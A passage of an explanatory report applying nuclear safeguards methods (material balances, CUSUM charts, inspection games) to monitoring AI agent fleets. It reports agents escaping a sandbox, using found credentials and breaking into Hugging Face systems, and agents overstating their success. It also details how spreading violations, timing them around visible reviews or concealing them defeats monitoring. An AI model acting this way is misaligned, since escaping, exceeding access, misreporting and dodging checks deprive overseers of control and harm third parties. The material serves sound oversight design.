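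Full investigations are best reserved for violations that reviewers have confirmed or cannot explain, including any from the random share. They need spare capacity because a serious incident can require a lot of work at once. Hall and Thompson report that during METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, the team repeatedly had to ask OpenAI to raise its limit on model use, which went from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million by the final visit. A violation from the random share deserves more effort than its own harm would justify, because at a 5 percent sampling rate it probably represents about 20 violations that the screening missed.

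## How can many small violations be caught when none looks serious?

Reviewers judge sessions one at a time, so an agent can do considerable harm through steps that each look trivial. If an agent overspends slightly every week, a reviewer who sees one of the payments will probably assume it was careless. Nuclear inspectors face the same problem with *protracted diversion*, the removal of material in small amounts over a long time. They look for it in the plant's accounts, where small losses add up even if nobody sees them happen.

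### Balancing a plant's books

Material unaccounted for, or MUF, is the gap between the books and the measurements:

MUF = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory

If nobody has taken anything and every measurement is perfect, MUF is zero.

*Test Procedures to Detect a Loss of Material in a Sequence* (Avenhaus, Beedgen and Sellinschegg, 1985) works through the accounts of an imaginary plant that extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel. The plant has about 451 kg of plutonium in its equipment. In five working days it receives 251 kg and ships 251 kg, so 451 kg should remain. If inspectors find only 441 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 10 kg, and they have to decide whether measurement error could explain it.

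Each of the two inventory measurements has a standard deviation of about 2.1 kg, and receipts and shipments together have one of about 2.7 kg. The squares of these three figures sum to 16, so MUF has a standard deviation of 4 kg. With a false alarm probability of 5 percent, the threshold is 1.645 × 4, or 6.6 kg, so a gap of 10 kg raises an alarm. If no material were missing, a gap that large would appear in 0.6 percent of periods. The test has a 95 percent chance of detecting a loss of 13.2 kg, but only a 64 percent chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg, the significant quantity for plutonium.

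A patient thief might take 1 kg in each period. This raises the chance of an alarm only from 5 to 8 percent, so the alarms would look much like the usual false ones. After 60 periods, or a year and a half of operation, the thief has 60 kg, enough for seven significant quantities.

Adding up the 60 balances can reveal the loss, but how well this works depends on the kind of measurement error. Avenhaus and colleagues put the standard deviation of the total at 20.8 kg if the plant recalibrates its instruments after every period, which gives an 89 percent chance of detecting the 60 kg loss. If the plant never recalibrates, the standard deviation is 154 kg and the chance is 10 percent. An instrument that reads 1 percent high on every delivery adds about 2.5 kg to MUF in every period, and these errors accumulate just as the thefts do.

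### Shorter periods or a longer total

Burr, Krieger and colleagues note that plants with a large throughput balance their accounts every 10 to 30 days. More frequent balances provide more information sooner, but *On Subdividing Material Balances in Time and/or Space* (Avenhaus and Jaech, 1981) disputes that they are better in every way.

Suppose a plant balances its accounts every month, with independent errors of equal size. The inspectors can test each month separately or test only the total for the year. Either way, they allow a 5 percent chance of a false alarm over the whole year, which leaves each monthly test with only 0.43 percent. The chances of detecting a loss by the end of the year are:

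| Total loss, in monthly standard deviations | How the thief takes it | Twelve monthly tests | One yearly test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | All in one month | 99% | 42% |
| 5 | Evenly over the year | 15% | 42% |
| 11.4 | All in one month | Almost 100% | 95% |
| 11.4 | Evenly over the year | 43% | 95% |

Monthly tests are better than a yearly test at detecting a sudden loss, and they detect it within the month. But a thief who knows about the monthly tests will spread the loss out. They then do much worse than the yearly test, which gives the same result however the loss is divided.

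Avenhaus and colleagues found the same pattern in their plutonium plant with two periods and a total loss of 19.89 kg. A test of the combined balance had a 95 percent chance of detecting the loss. Separate tests of each period had an 88 percent chance if the thief took half in each period, and a 99.9 percent chance if the thief took all of it in the second.

Avenhaus and Jaech proved the general result by treating the problem as a game. If the inspector knew how the thief had divided the loss between periods, the Neyman-Pearson lemma would give the best test, a weighted sum of the balances. The thief therefore chooses the division that gives even this test the lowest chance of detecting the loss. That division makes each period's loss proportional to the covariance between that period's balance and the sum of all the balances, which puts most of the loss where the accounts are least certain.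 The best weights against it are all equal, so the best test is the plain sum. The intermediate inventories cancel in this sum, because each one closes one period and opens the next, leaving a single balance for the whole year. The formula for a single measurement gives the test's detection probability, with the total loss as the shift and the standard deviation of the yearly balance as the noise.

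The sum depends only on the total loss, so the thief gains nothing by dividing the loss differently. No other test does better against the division that is worst for the inspector. The 2002 survey *Inspection games* by Avenhaus and colleagues solves two models in full, one of which is material accountancy.

The result depends on several assumptions. *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy* (Avenhaus and Zamir, 1994) sets out three: the thief decides at the start how much to steal in total and how to divide it, and cannot change the plan; the inspector raises an alarm only at the end; and the timing of detection does not matter. The calculation also requires normally distributed errors with known covariances and, as the 1985 study notes, accounts that the operator has not falsified.

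Avenhaus and Zamir then changed some of these assumptions in a two-period game. They made the inspector lose more from early diversion and let the thief abandon the plan if the first balance looked suspicious. In this game, the inspector does use the option of raising an alarm after the first period. The equations were too complex to solve by algebra, so Avenhaus and Zamir solved them numerically.

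The yearly test also assumes that the loss falls within one accounting year. Burr, Hamada and Skurikhin (2012), in *Development of Pattern Recognition Options for Combining Safeguards Subsystems*, considered a loss spread over twelve consecutive periods that could start at any time. The yearly test's probability of detecting the loss fell from 95 to 75 percent. This is the expected result if half the loss falls in each of two accounting years, since each yearly test then has a 50 percent chance of detecting its half. A scan test, which checks for an unusually high total in any run of periods, reached 94 percent.

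These assumptions fit an agent fleet poorly. A misbehaving agent may have no plan for the year, and its company would want to know about a loss long before the accounts closed. But the result is still a good reason not to rely on weekly tests alone. The company can keep a yearly total to catch slow losses and use a different kind of test to catch problems early.

### A running total that forgets good weeks

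The usual choice is the cumulative sum, or *CUSUM*, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 and which factories use for quality control. For each period t, the inspector takes the balance, subtracts its normal value and divides by its standard deviation to get x(t). The running total is

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k)

A running total starts at zero and triggers an alarm when it exceeds a limit h. Subtracting an allowance k each period makes the total drift downward in ordinary periods.

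Suppose k = 0.5 and the first four weekly balances are 1.2, 0.3, 1.6 and 0.9 standard deviations above normal. The running total goes to 0.7, 0.5, 1.6 and then 2.0. If the fifth balance is 1.9 standard deviations below normal, the total falls to −0.4, so the rule resets it to zero. Without this reset, six months of unusually low balances could hide the next six months of theft.

If inspectors keep a CUSUM running indefinitely, it will eventually raise a false alarm, so a total false alarm probability is no longer a useful measure. Statisticians use the *average run length* instead, which is the average number of periods until an alarm. It should be long when nothing is wrong and short when there is a loss. For a test that looks at each period separately, it is simply one divided by the chance of an alarm in a single period. For a CUSUM, it requires a table or a computer:

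| Loss per week, in standard deviations | CUSUM, k = 0.25, h = 8 | CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 5 | CUSUM, k = 1, h = 2.5 | Separate weekly tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 737 weeks | 931 | 716 | 931 |
| 0.25 | 84 | 142 | 206 | 415 |
| 0.5 | 29 | 38 | 68 | 196 |
| 1 | 11 | 10 | 13 | 52 |
| 2 | 5.2 | 4.0 | 3.3 | 7.0 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 1.9 | 2.1 |

With k = 0.5 and h = 5, the CUSUM detects a weekly loss of one standard deviation after about ten weeks on average. Separate weekly tests with the same false alarm rate would take a year. For a loss of three standard deviations, the separate tests are slightly faster.

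*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, gives an average of 465 periods between false alarms for a two-sided chart with the same k and h. A two-sided chart keeps a second total for balances below normal, so it has twice as many false alarms. A chart that tracks only losses averages 931 periods between false alarms. With weekly periods, the probability of a false alarm is a little over 5 percent a year, and Sandia National Laboratories' *Exercise 4* describes 5 percent a year as the common setting for safeguards tests.

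Sandia National Laboratories' *Page's trend test*, a guide to its accounting software, suggests setting k at half the loss that the inspector wants to detect. A small k suits slow losses and a large k sudden ones, as the table shows. Inspectors sometimes run one chart with a small k and another with a large k. The second chart adds its own false alarms, though, and Avenhaus and colleagues warn that running every available test at once would put the false alarm rate out of control.

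No CUSUM setting removes the advantage of stealing slowly. With k = 0.5, a thief who takes three standard deviations a week gets an average of about eight in total before the alarm, while one who takes a quarter of a standard deviation a week gets about 35. The yearly total is better at catching the slower thief, who has a 56 percent chance of exceeding the yearly threshold but only about a 30 percent chance of setting off the CUSUM within the year.

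#### When the error persists

The CUSUM also needs protection from persistent measurement errors. Avenhaus and colleagues tested several methods on a 30 kg loss from their plutonium plant, spread over the first 40 of 60 periods, with no recalibration. With a total false alarm probability of 5 percent, a running sum of the balances and a CUSUM of the original balances each had an 8 percent chance of detecting the loss, while a CUSUM of adjusted balances had a 76 percent chance.

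The adjustment subtracts from each balance the part predictable from earlier balances. If an instrument always reads high, the first few balances show this and the later ones are corrected for it. A change in the rate of loss then stands out, including the end of a theft. But the method can barely detect a thief who takes the same amount in every period, because a constant theft looks like a constant calibration error. By the formula for the yearly total, even the best test can guarantee only a 7 percent chance of detecting a 30 kg loss if it is spread across the periods in the way that is hardest to detect. Only an outside check of the instruments, such as weighing a known standard, can distinguish a constant theft from a calibration error.

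If an agent has misbehaved at a constant rate since its first day, a company that calculates the agent's baseline from those early weeks will count the violations as normal. A safer baseline would come from closely supervised sessions or from other agents that do the same work.

### What can be balanced for an agent

A material balance works because plutonium cannot vanish. Plutonium that entered the plant and did not leave must still be there. Some of the resources that agents use obey a similar rule:

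| Resource | Balance | Innocent reasons for a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Opening balance + deposits − approved payments − closing balance | Bank fees, payments in transit |
| Tokens | Tokens the model provider billed − tokens in the session logs | Retries, failed requests |
| Computing time | Hours the machines ran − hours charged to tasks − idle hours | Start-up time, rounding |
| Credentials | Keys in use at the start + keys issued − keys returned or expired − keys still in use | Late paperwork |
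| Data sent out | Data that left the network − data in approved transfers | Software updates, technical overhead |

Computers can count dollars, tokens and keys exactly, which gives these accounts an advantage over a plant's. The IAEA's manual separates measurement errors from mistakes, in which someone records a different value from the one measured. In a company's accounts, nearly all innocent gaps come from mistakes, delays and differences in definition, and staff can trace many of them to a particular entry. For credentials, the gap should be zero, so a company that issued 40 keys and can account for only 39 doesn't need a statistical test to justify looking for the missing one.

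Data is the weakest entry in the table. An agent that copies a customer file leaves the original in place, so counting the files in storage wouldn't reveal the copying. The company can measure only the data that crosses the boundary of its network, and volume is a poor measure of harm because a short password can do more damage than a gigabyte of video.

The two sides of a balance also have to come from separate records. The token balance is useful because the provider writes the bill and the company writes the logs. If an agent could edit both, it could make the gap zero. Even when no one has tampered with the records, the balance reveals only resource use missing from the logs. If an agent runs an unauthorized task within an authorized session, the tokens appear in both the bill and the session log, so there is no gap and someone has to review the session to detect the task.

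*Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* points out that accounts strict enough to expose a dishonest operator would also help an operator find dishonest insiders. A company with a fleet of agents is like an operator looking for dishonest insiders. It can measure whatever it likes and doesn't have to negotiate for access to the accounts.

For example, suppose each agent in the invented fleet uses a million tokens per session, or 20 million a week. The bill normally exceeds the logs by 200,000 tokens a week, with a standard deviation of 50,000. One agent then starts doing unrecorded work that uses an extra 50,000 tokens a week, a quarter of 1 percent of its total. If the company tested every agent each week at a 5 percent false alarm rate, it would have a 26 percent chance of flagging this agent in a given week, and it would also flag about 250 innocent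 agents. A CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 would take ten weeks on average to flag the agent. By then, the unrecorded work would have used 500,000 tokens, half of what one ordinary session uses.

### One chart per agent, or one for the fleet

If the company ran a separate CUSUM for each of the 5,000 agents, it would get 5,000/931, or about five, false alarms a week. With two-sided charts, which would also detect an agent whose logs exceeded its bill, it would get about 11. Both numbers are small compared with the thousands of alarms from automated session reviews. If the company used two one-sided charts for each agent, one for slow losses (k = 0.25, h = 8) and one for sudden losses (k = 1, h = 2.5), it could get up to 14 false alarms a week.

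The company could instead add up the gaps for a whole stratum or for the fleet and keep a single chart of the total. If the agents' fluctuations are independent, the standard deviation of the total grows only with the square root of the number of agents. For the 200 agents in stratum C, which can move money or hold administrator rights, it is about 14 times that of one agent, and for all 5,000 it is about 71 times. The best level for a chart depends on how many agents are involved:

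| Unrecorded use | Chart for one such agent | Chart for stratum C | Chart for the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent in C uses 50,000 extra tokens a week | 10 weeks | 520 weeks | 830 weeks |
| Every agent in C uses 12,500 extra | 142 weeks | 2 weeks | 19 weeks |
| Every agent in the fleet uses 2,500 extra | 620 weeks | 19 weeks | 2 weeks |

A single agent's loss is almost invisible in the fleet's total. But if every agent takes a tiny amount, the fleet chart reveals it within about two weeks, while any one agent's chart would take 12 years. The number of alarms from the individual charts is also some evidence of such widespread losses, because stratum C would eventually produce about 1.4 alarms a week instead of one every five weeks.

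The company can use both approaches. One chart for each of the three strata and one for the whole fleet would add four charts to the 5,000, and about one false alarm every four and a half years.

The Los Alamos simulations by Burr and colleagues show the same trade-off in a reprocessing plant. When one tank had a large loss, readings from that tank alone had a 99 percent chance of detecting it, compared with 50 percent for three balances of the whole area. When a very large loss was spread over all the tanks, the single tank's readings had only a 5 percent chance of detecting it, the same as the false alarm rate, while the three balances had a 95 percent chance. A single test that pooled all the readings and balances had an 85 percent chance of detecting the first loss but only a 32 percent chance of detecting the second, because the many uninformative readings obscured the useful ones. This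 is a reason to keep separate charts at each level rather than merge everything into a single score.

The figures for the fleet chart are optimistic if something affects all the agents at once. Suppose changes in the provider's billing make every agent's gap rise or fall together from week to week, with a standard deviation of 5,000 tokens. This would be negligible on one agent's chart, but across 5,000 agents it adds up to a standard deviation of 25 million tokens, seven times that of the fleet's independent fluctuations. The fleet chart would then take about 39 weeks, instead of two, to reveal the loss in the last row. The company could recover some of the lost sensitivity by comparing its bill with the provider's published changes.

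### When nothing is conserved

Deception and poor judgment don't create a shortfall in any account. If an agent overstates the quality of its work, or slightly favors one supplier's bids each time, the company has no starting quantity against which to measure a loss. The payments will still match the invoices, even if such behavior eventually costs the company money.

The company can still chart how often reviewers find a particular kind of behavior. Suppose reviewers read 1,000 randomly chosen sessions a week and normally judge that the agent overstated its success in 2 percent of them, close to the rate Zhang found in real coding sessions. They would average 20 cases a week, with a standard deviation of 4.4. If the true rate rose to 2.5 percent, the average would rise to 25, a shift of 1.1 standard deviations. A CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 would detect this after eight or nine weeks, even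 though no single case looked worse than before.

This kind of chart works better for a stratum than for one agent. An agent with 20 sessions a week would average 0.4 cases a week even if reviewers read every session, and the run lengths in the tables do not apply to counts that are nearly always zero or one.

A *rate chart* of this kind can show that something has changed, but not how much misconduct there is. Its normal value is whatever rate the reviewers found before, whereas a material balance has a natural zero. If 2 percent was already too high, the chart will not signal a problem while the rate stays there. The chart also depends on reviewers keeping the same standards. An update to the AI model that does the reviewing could make the rate jump even if the agents have not changed. As with automated screening, better concealment by the agents would look like an improvement, so the company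 should use a two-sided chart and investigate an unexplained fall as seriously as a rise. Rereading a fixed set of old sessions every week, as a plant weighs a known standard, would show whether the reviewers had changed, but it would not reveal a new method of concealment absent from those sessions.

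## How soon must a violation be found, and when should reviews take place?

A CUSUM that takes ten weeks to detect a loss is fast enough only if ten weeks of losses do little harm. Nuclear inspectors have stricter deadlines, because a state that diverted plutonium could make weapon parts from it within weeks. An AI agent can do serious harm in minutes, so a company has to decide which violations it must prevent rather than detect afterwards.

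### How long it takes to make a weapon

The IAEA bases its deadlines on *conversion time*, the time a state would need to turn diverted material into the metal parts of a nuclear explosive. The IAEA gives these estimates in its safeguards glossary:

| Starting material | Conversion time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7 to 10 days |
| Pure compounds of either, fresh fuel containing plutonium, scrap | 1 to 3 weeks |
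| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used fuel | 1 to 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium, thorium | 3 to 12 months |

These estimates assume that the state has already built its conversion plants, rehearsed the process and made the other parts of the weapon. They leave out the time needed to transport the material and assemble the device.

The IAEA's traditional inspection goal therefore has two parts. The quantity part concerns the loss of a significant quantity over a whole accounting period. The timeliness part concerns *abrupt diversion*, in which a state takes a significant quantity in a single action. If inspectors relied on a yearly balance alone, they might discover a theft of plutonium metal almost a year after the weapon parts were ready, so they also make *interim inspections* during the year.

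### When to make a single surprise visit

An interim inspection is most useful soon after a theft, but the thief can choose when to act. Derman studied a similar problem in 1961, in which a machine fails unnoticed and losses grow until someone checks it. He assumed that the failure comes at the worst possible time, as it would if a clever thief chose the timing.

*On the Asymptotic Behavior of a Discrete Time Inspection Game* (Krieger, 2008) solves the case of one interim inspection a year. A thorough inspection at the end of the year is certain to reveal any violation, and the interim one is certain to reveal any that has already begun. The inspector wants to minimize the time between violation and detection, and the violator wants to maximize it. Each chooses a date without knowing the other's choice.

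If the inspector always comes at the end of June, a violator who starts on January 1 or just after the visit has six months. Any other fixed date leaves a longer gap on one side. Suppose instead that the inspector picks the end of March with probability 1/3, June with probability 1/2 and September with probability 1/6. The violator then has this long before detection:

| Violation starts | March visit | June visit | September visit | Average |
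|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1 | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months | 5.5 months |
| Early April | 9 | 3 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Early July | 6 | 6 | 3 | 5.5 |
| Early October | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The violator can now go undetected for at most 5.5 months on average. Adding more possible dates lowers this limit further. If the visit can come at any moment, the limit falls to 1/e of a year (e is about 2.718), or about 4.4 months.

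To see where this number comes from, let t be the fraction of the year that has passed. A violator who waits slightly longer before starting loses that much undetected time. But if the inspector comes during the wait, the violator gains the rest of the year, 1 − t. The two effects balance if the inspector's probability of coming per unit of time is 1/(1 − t). These probabilities add up to one when t reaches 1 − 1/e, or 0.632, so the inspector never comes after mid-August. A violator who starts then goes undetected for the remaining 4.4 months of the year, and any earlier start gives the same undetected time on average.

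Random timing helps only if the inspector uses the right probabilities. If the inspection were equally likely to fall on any day of the year, a violator who started on January 1 would still go undetected for six months on average. Visits late in the year are largely wasted, because the year-end inspection will soon find the violation anyway.

#### What the violator can see

The violator may be able to wait for the inspection before deciding when to act. *Playing for time* (Avenhaus and Canty, 2005) analyzes this version of the inspection game, including false alarms and missed violations. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) compares it with Diamond's 1982 version, in which the violator cannot see the inspections. Inspections should take place on a fixed date if the violator can see them, and at random times otherwise.

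Randomizing the date of the visit does not help against a violator who can see when it happens. The violator can start on January 1 and go undetected until the visit, or start immediately after the visit and go undetected for the remaining time. The average undetected time under either option depends only on the average date of the visit.

Rothenstein and Zamir (2002), in *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time*, extended Diamond's one-inspection game to inspections that can miss a violation. Avenhaus gives formulas for both versions, and without false alarms they produce these results:

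| Chance that the visit reveals an existing violation | Violator sees the visit | Violator does not see it |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.0 months undetected | 4.4 months |
| 80% | 6.7 months | 5.4 months |

With a sensitivity of 80 percent, hiding the visit reduces the violator's time by more than making a visible inspection perfect would.

In these games, each extra day of delay is equally bad. *Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001) instead introduces a *critical time*, within which inspectors must detect a violation. This is closer to the idea of conversion times. Suppose the critical time is three months and the inspector can make one interim visit, at the end of March, June or September. If the violator knows the date, the inspector has no chance of detecting the violation in time. If the three dates are equally likely, the chance is one in three. To be certain, the inspector would have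 to visit on all three dates.

#### Short notice

Inspectors can use *short-notice random inspections*, which come at unpredictable times with little warning. With more warning, a state could borrow material from another plant to hide a shortage while the inspectors are there, a method that the IAEA lists in its glossary. If the borrowed material takes two days to arrive, inspectors who give a week's notice might find nothing wrong, while those who give two hours' notice would find the shortage. The IAEA also considers whether conditions in a country allow such inspections to work.

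Random checks can also lose their surprise if people recognize the inspectors. In 1997, Munich's city treasurer complained that ticket inspectors on public transport collected only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus suggests this was partly because habitual fare-dodgers often spotted the inspectors before they could check anyone.

### How often to look at an agent

The yearly game applies directly to a long agent session with a review at the end. For a ten-day session, one surprise review should come in the first 6.3 days. A violation could then go unnoticed for at most 3.7 days on average, compared with five days if the agent knew the review would come halfway through.

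This advantage disappears if the agent can tell that it has been reviewed. Pausing the session or opening files in the agent's workspace may reveal the review. Reading a copy of the transcript on a separate system is more like remote surveillance, which Avenhaus and Krieger give as an example of an inspection the operator cannot observe.

Many agents work without any equivalent of a year-end inspection. A company can review them at random moments, at an average rate of r reviews a day, with each review covering everything the agent has done since the last one. If the day is divided into n short intervals, the chance of a review in each is r/n, and the chance of none all day is (1 − r/n)^n. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches e^(−r). The chance of at least one review within t days is therefore

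1 − e^(−rt)

For a 90 percent chance within one day, e^(−r) has to equal 0.1, which requires r to be about 2.3. The required rate rises in proportion as the deadline gets shorter. The last column applies it to the 200 agents in stratum C of the invented fleet, which can move money or hold administrator rights:

| Time before the harm is done | Reviews per agent per day, 50% chance | 90% chance | Weekly reviews in stratum C, 90% chance |
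|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 0.1 | 0.33 | 461 |
| One day | 0.7 | 2.3 | 3,224 |
| One hour | 17 | 55 | about 77,000 |
| One minute | 998 | 3,316 | about 4.6 million |

Meeting a one-day deadline for 200 agents would take a lot of reviewing, but it is possible. With a one-minute deadline, each agent would need a review every 26 seconds on average, which amounts to continuous monitoring.

The rates needed in practice are higher, because a review has to recognize the violation and someone has to act on it. With a sensitivity of 0.8 and unrelated misses, the rate for a one-day deadline rises from 2.3 to 2.9. If reading the record and stopping the agent also took two hours, the review would have to begin within 22 hours, and the rate would rise to 3.1. If the deadline were one hour, a two-hour response would miss it no matter how many reviews took place.

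#### Random or regular reviews

One review every 24 hours would be certain to examine each violation within a day, with fewer than half as many reviews as the random plan. However, an agent that knew the schedule could act just after a review and remove the evidence before the next. The following comparison assumes one perfect review a day on average and an agent that knows how the company schedules them:

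| Timing of reviews | Longest average delay, agent can't see reviews | Longest average delay, agent can see reviews | Chance of catching a violation that is visible for one hour, agent can see reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same time every day | 24 hours | 24 hours | 0% |
| One random moment in each calendar day | 15 hours | up to 36 hours | 0% |
| Completely random, one a day on average | 24 hours | 24 hours | 4% |

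If agents can't see the reviews, one review at a random time each day gives the shortest delay. If they can, an agent can wait for a review that comes just after midnight, knowing that the next won't come until the following day. Reviews at completely random times don't have this weakness, because an agent can't use the time of the last review to predict the next. One review at a random time each day is probably best for a company with tamper-proof logs, because the evidence stays in the log and the agent can't tell whether anyone has read it.

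### The July break-in, replayed

The attack on Hugging Face took several days, which gave OpenAI time to intervene. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, one of its agents got past the company's network controls and onto the public internet late on July 9. The next day, an agent found 14 sets of Hugging Face login credentials in a public dataset and shared them with other agents. Agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and July 13. OpenAI detected suspicious internal activity on July 19, six days after the break-in ended, and began to contain it on July 20.

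OpenAI later replayed the incident with its improved monitoring system, which reportedly raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them. The alert would have come more than 30 hours before the agents compromised Hugging Face. Perfect reviewers checking the escaping agent at random times, once a day on average, would have had a 71 percent chance of seeing the escape within 30 hours. At an average of 2.3 reviews a day, the chance would have been 94 percent.

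The replay was an easier test than a new attack would be, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring after learning how this one unfolded. The replay also does not show what people would have done with the alert. On June 27, a security tool had warned OpenAI that something was scanning its research network. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test in which agents were using a software service as an improvised message board, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop.

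The agents' activity crashed that service, and on July 5 responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials, and the cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. An alert after 30 minutes would therefore have prevented the break-in only if someone had been ready to respond by stopping the agents.

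Besides changing its alerts, OpenAI has since made isolation stricter and paused one type of training for two weeks for models intended for release, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*. Isolation matters because many harmful actions take far less than 30 minutes.

### What has to be stopped in advance

For each kind of harm, a company can compare the time before the harm becomes irreversible with the time it needs to review a session and respond:

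| Violation | Time before it is hard to undo | Suitable control |
|---|---|---|
| Sending customer data or a password outside the company | Seconds | Block the transfer |
| Making an instant payment | Seconds or minutes | Require approval first |
| Adding unsafe code to a product | Hours or days, until release | Random reviews before release |
| Wasting small amounts of computing time | Weeks | Random reviews and running accounts |

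The times are illustrative, and a company would have to estimate its own. Sampling can still reveal a data leak, which helps the company warn customers and prevent another, but it can't bring the data back.

Blocking and approval also have drawbacks. If an automated blocker in stratum C had a 5 percent false alarm rate, it would interrupt about 200 harmless sessions a week. If people instead approved one risky action in each of the 4,000 weekly sessions, at two minutes each, the work would take 133 hours a week and occupy three or four people. Approvers who see only one action may also miss a harmful combination of steps. OpenAI reports that its monitor for long-running sessions, which looks for such combinations, can pause a session and alert the user. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists blocking safeguards alongside sandboxing and monitoring.

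A company can also lengthen the time before harm becomes irreversible, which nuclear inspectors cannot do once a state has diverted plutonium metal. If payments wait 24 hours before they leave the bank, reviewers have a day to find an unauthorized one. If deleted files stay recoverable for 30 days, reviews at random times, averaging one a week, give a 98.6 percent chance that someone will check the agent's record in time to restore them. The agent must not be able to shorten these delays or erase the backups, because it could then make the harm irreversible before a review.

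## Does the prospect of review deter AI agents?

A review that comes too late to undo one violation could still prevent others if agents behave better because they expect a review. Nuclear safeguards are also meant to deter, but a state that cheats risks sanctions and isolation, while an AI agent has no money or reputation to lose.

### The basic inspection game

*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) describes the standard game using four quantities. The inspected party gains g from a violation and incurs a larger penalty, p, if caught. An inspection costs the inspector k, and catching a violation gives the inspector a larger reward, r.

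Neither side can settle on a fixed choice. If the inspector always inspects, nobody commits violations, so the inspections are a waste of money. If the inspector then stops, violations become worthwhile again. The only equilibrium is for both sides to choose at random.

If the probability of inspection is y, a violation yields g − yp on average and compliance yields zero, so the two are equally attractive when y = g/p. If the probability of a violation is x, an inspection yields the inspector xr − k on average, which is zero when x = k/r.

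For example, suppose the penalty for a violation is 20 times the gain, a review costs $10, and catching a violation prevents $500 of harm. In equilibrium, the company reviews 5 percent of sessions, and 2 percent of sessions contain violations. If the company doubles the penalty, the review rate falls to 2.5 percent, but the violation rate stays at 2 percent because it depends only on the cost of a review and the harm prevented by catching a violation. The higher penalty discourages violations at first, which makes reviews less worthwhile, so the company cuts them until a violation is as attractive as before.

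Reviewers' mistakes raise the review rate needed for deterrence. If reviewers have a sensitivity of s and a false alarm probability of α, the rate has to reach g/(p(s − α)). With a sensitivity of 0.8 and 5 percent false alarms, a rate that would be 5 percent with error-free reviewers rises to 6.7 percent. False alarms raise the rate because they punish honest agents too, which makes honesty less attractive.

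Ishikawa and Fontanari dispute the claim that penalties make no difference. They simulated groups of citizens and inspectors who copy more successful peers. In very large groups, crime and inspection rise and fall in cycles around the equilibrium. In smaller groups, chance eventually wipes out one of the strategies. Crime was more likely to disappear when penalties were high or barely above the gain from crime than when they were moderate.

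When inspectors were extremely scarce, however, the outcome depended on how common crime was at the start, and neither the penalty nor the gain had any effect. If crime was initially rarer than k/r, inspecting brought a net loss, and everyone ended up a criminal. An agent fleet with few reviewers resembles this case more than the others. In the simulations, a strategy never returns once it has died out, whereas in a fleet a new model or an unfamiliar task could bring violations back.

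### Announcing the rate in advance

The inspector can do much better by committing publicly to a review rate and keeping to it whatever the reviews find. Game theorists call this *inspector leadership*. In the example, the company would announce a rate slightly above 5 percent. Violations would then lose more than they gained on average, so a rational agent would always comply. For 100,000 sessions a week, the two approaches compare as follows:

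| | No commitment | Public commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 5,000 | Slightly more than 5,000 |
| Violations | 2,000 | 0 |
| Cost of reviews | $50,000 | Slightly more than $50,000 |
| Harm from undetected violations | $950,000 | $0 |

When the reviewer commits to a review policy in advance, higher penalties also help, because they lower the review rate needed for deterrence. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) proves a similar result for audits of people who apply for benefits or credit. If the auditor commits first, raising the penalty or lowering the cost of an audit can only help.

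In one example from Das and colleagues, an applicant gains 1 by lying and faces a penalty of 4 if audited, so the auditor has to check more than a quarter of the higher claims. At exactly a quarter, applicants are indifferent between lying and telling the truth, and Das and colleagues assume they do whatever is worst for the auditor. By their formulas, the auditor's payoff is 0.25 at that rate and almost 1.875 just above it. A company that has only a rough idea of the gain from a violation therefore needs to set its review rate well above the threshold it estimates.

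The commitment to review is also hard to keep. If deterrence works, 5,000 reviews a week will find no misconduct, and someone will suggest cutting them to save money. A contract with an outside auditor would make the reviews harder to cancel.

The sampling plan for the invented fleet fixes the review rates, so the company can calculate the penalty needed for deterrence. With perfect reviewers and a 95 percent detection probability, the penalty would have to exceed 34 times the gain in stratum A, about four times in B and 1.05 times in C.

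### Who would pay the penalty?

These calculations assume a player with something to lose. A developer can penalize an agent through training by giving a low reward to sessions in which reviewers found violations, which makes similar behavior less likely in later versions of the model. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "incentive" in this limited sense, to mean that training raises the probability of a behavior, without assuming that the model thinks about rewards. The penalty comes after the violation and changes only the next version. If a company rents a model and never sends its findings to the developer, its reviews will not change the model.

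A threat could also affect an agent during the session if training has given it a goal that detection would frustrate, such as passing a test. But the company doesn't know how much the agent values that goal, so it can't calculate g/p. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) studies incentives for AI agents whose preferences and abilities are both unknown. In its framework, an agent can hide an ability but can't fake one it lacks, so the incentives have to reward honesty as well as obedience.

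The penalty could instead fall on the developer. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) considers a provider that might secretly substitute a cheaper model. The customer pays according to the quality of the work and can pay extra to inspect it more closely. In theory, the customer could promise an enormous payment for passing an inspection but almost never inspect, and so spend almost nothing on inspections.

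Saig and colleagues consider this unrealistic and examine two restrictions. In one, the customer cannot commit to a probability of inspection. In the other, the customer cannot pay more after an inspection than without one. Under either restriction, random inspection can still help the customer and never hurts, but its cost no longer shrinks toward zero.

Reviews may well deter an engineer from giving an agent administrator rights it does not need, because people who operate or use agents can lose money or their jobs. The prospect of review gives the agent itself no reason to behave better. If an agent breaks clear rules, punishing its operator can at most persuade the operator to choose another model.

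### Agents that can hide what they did

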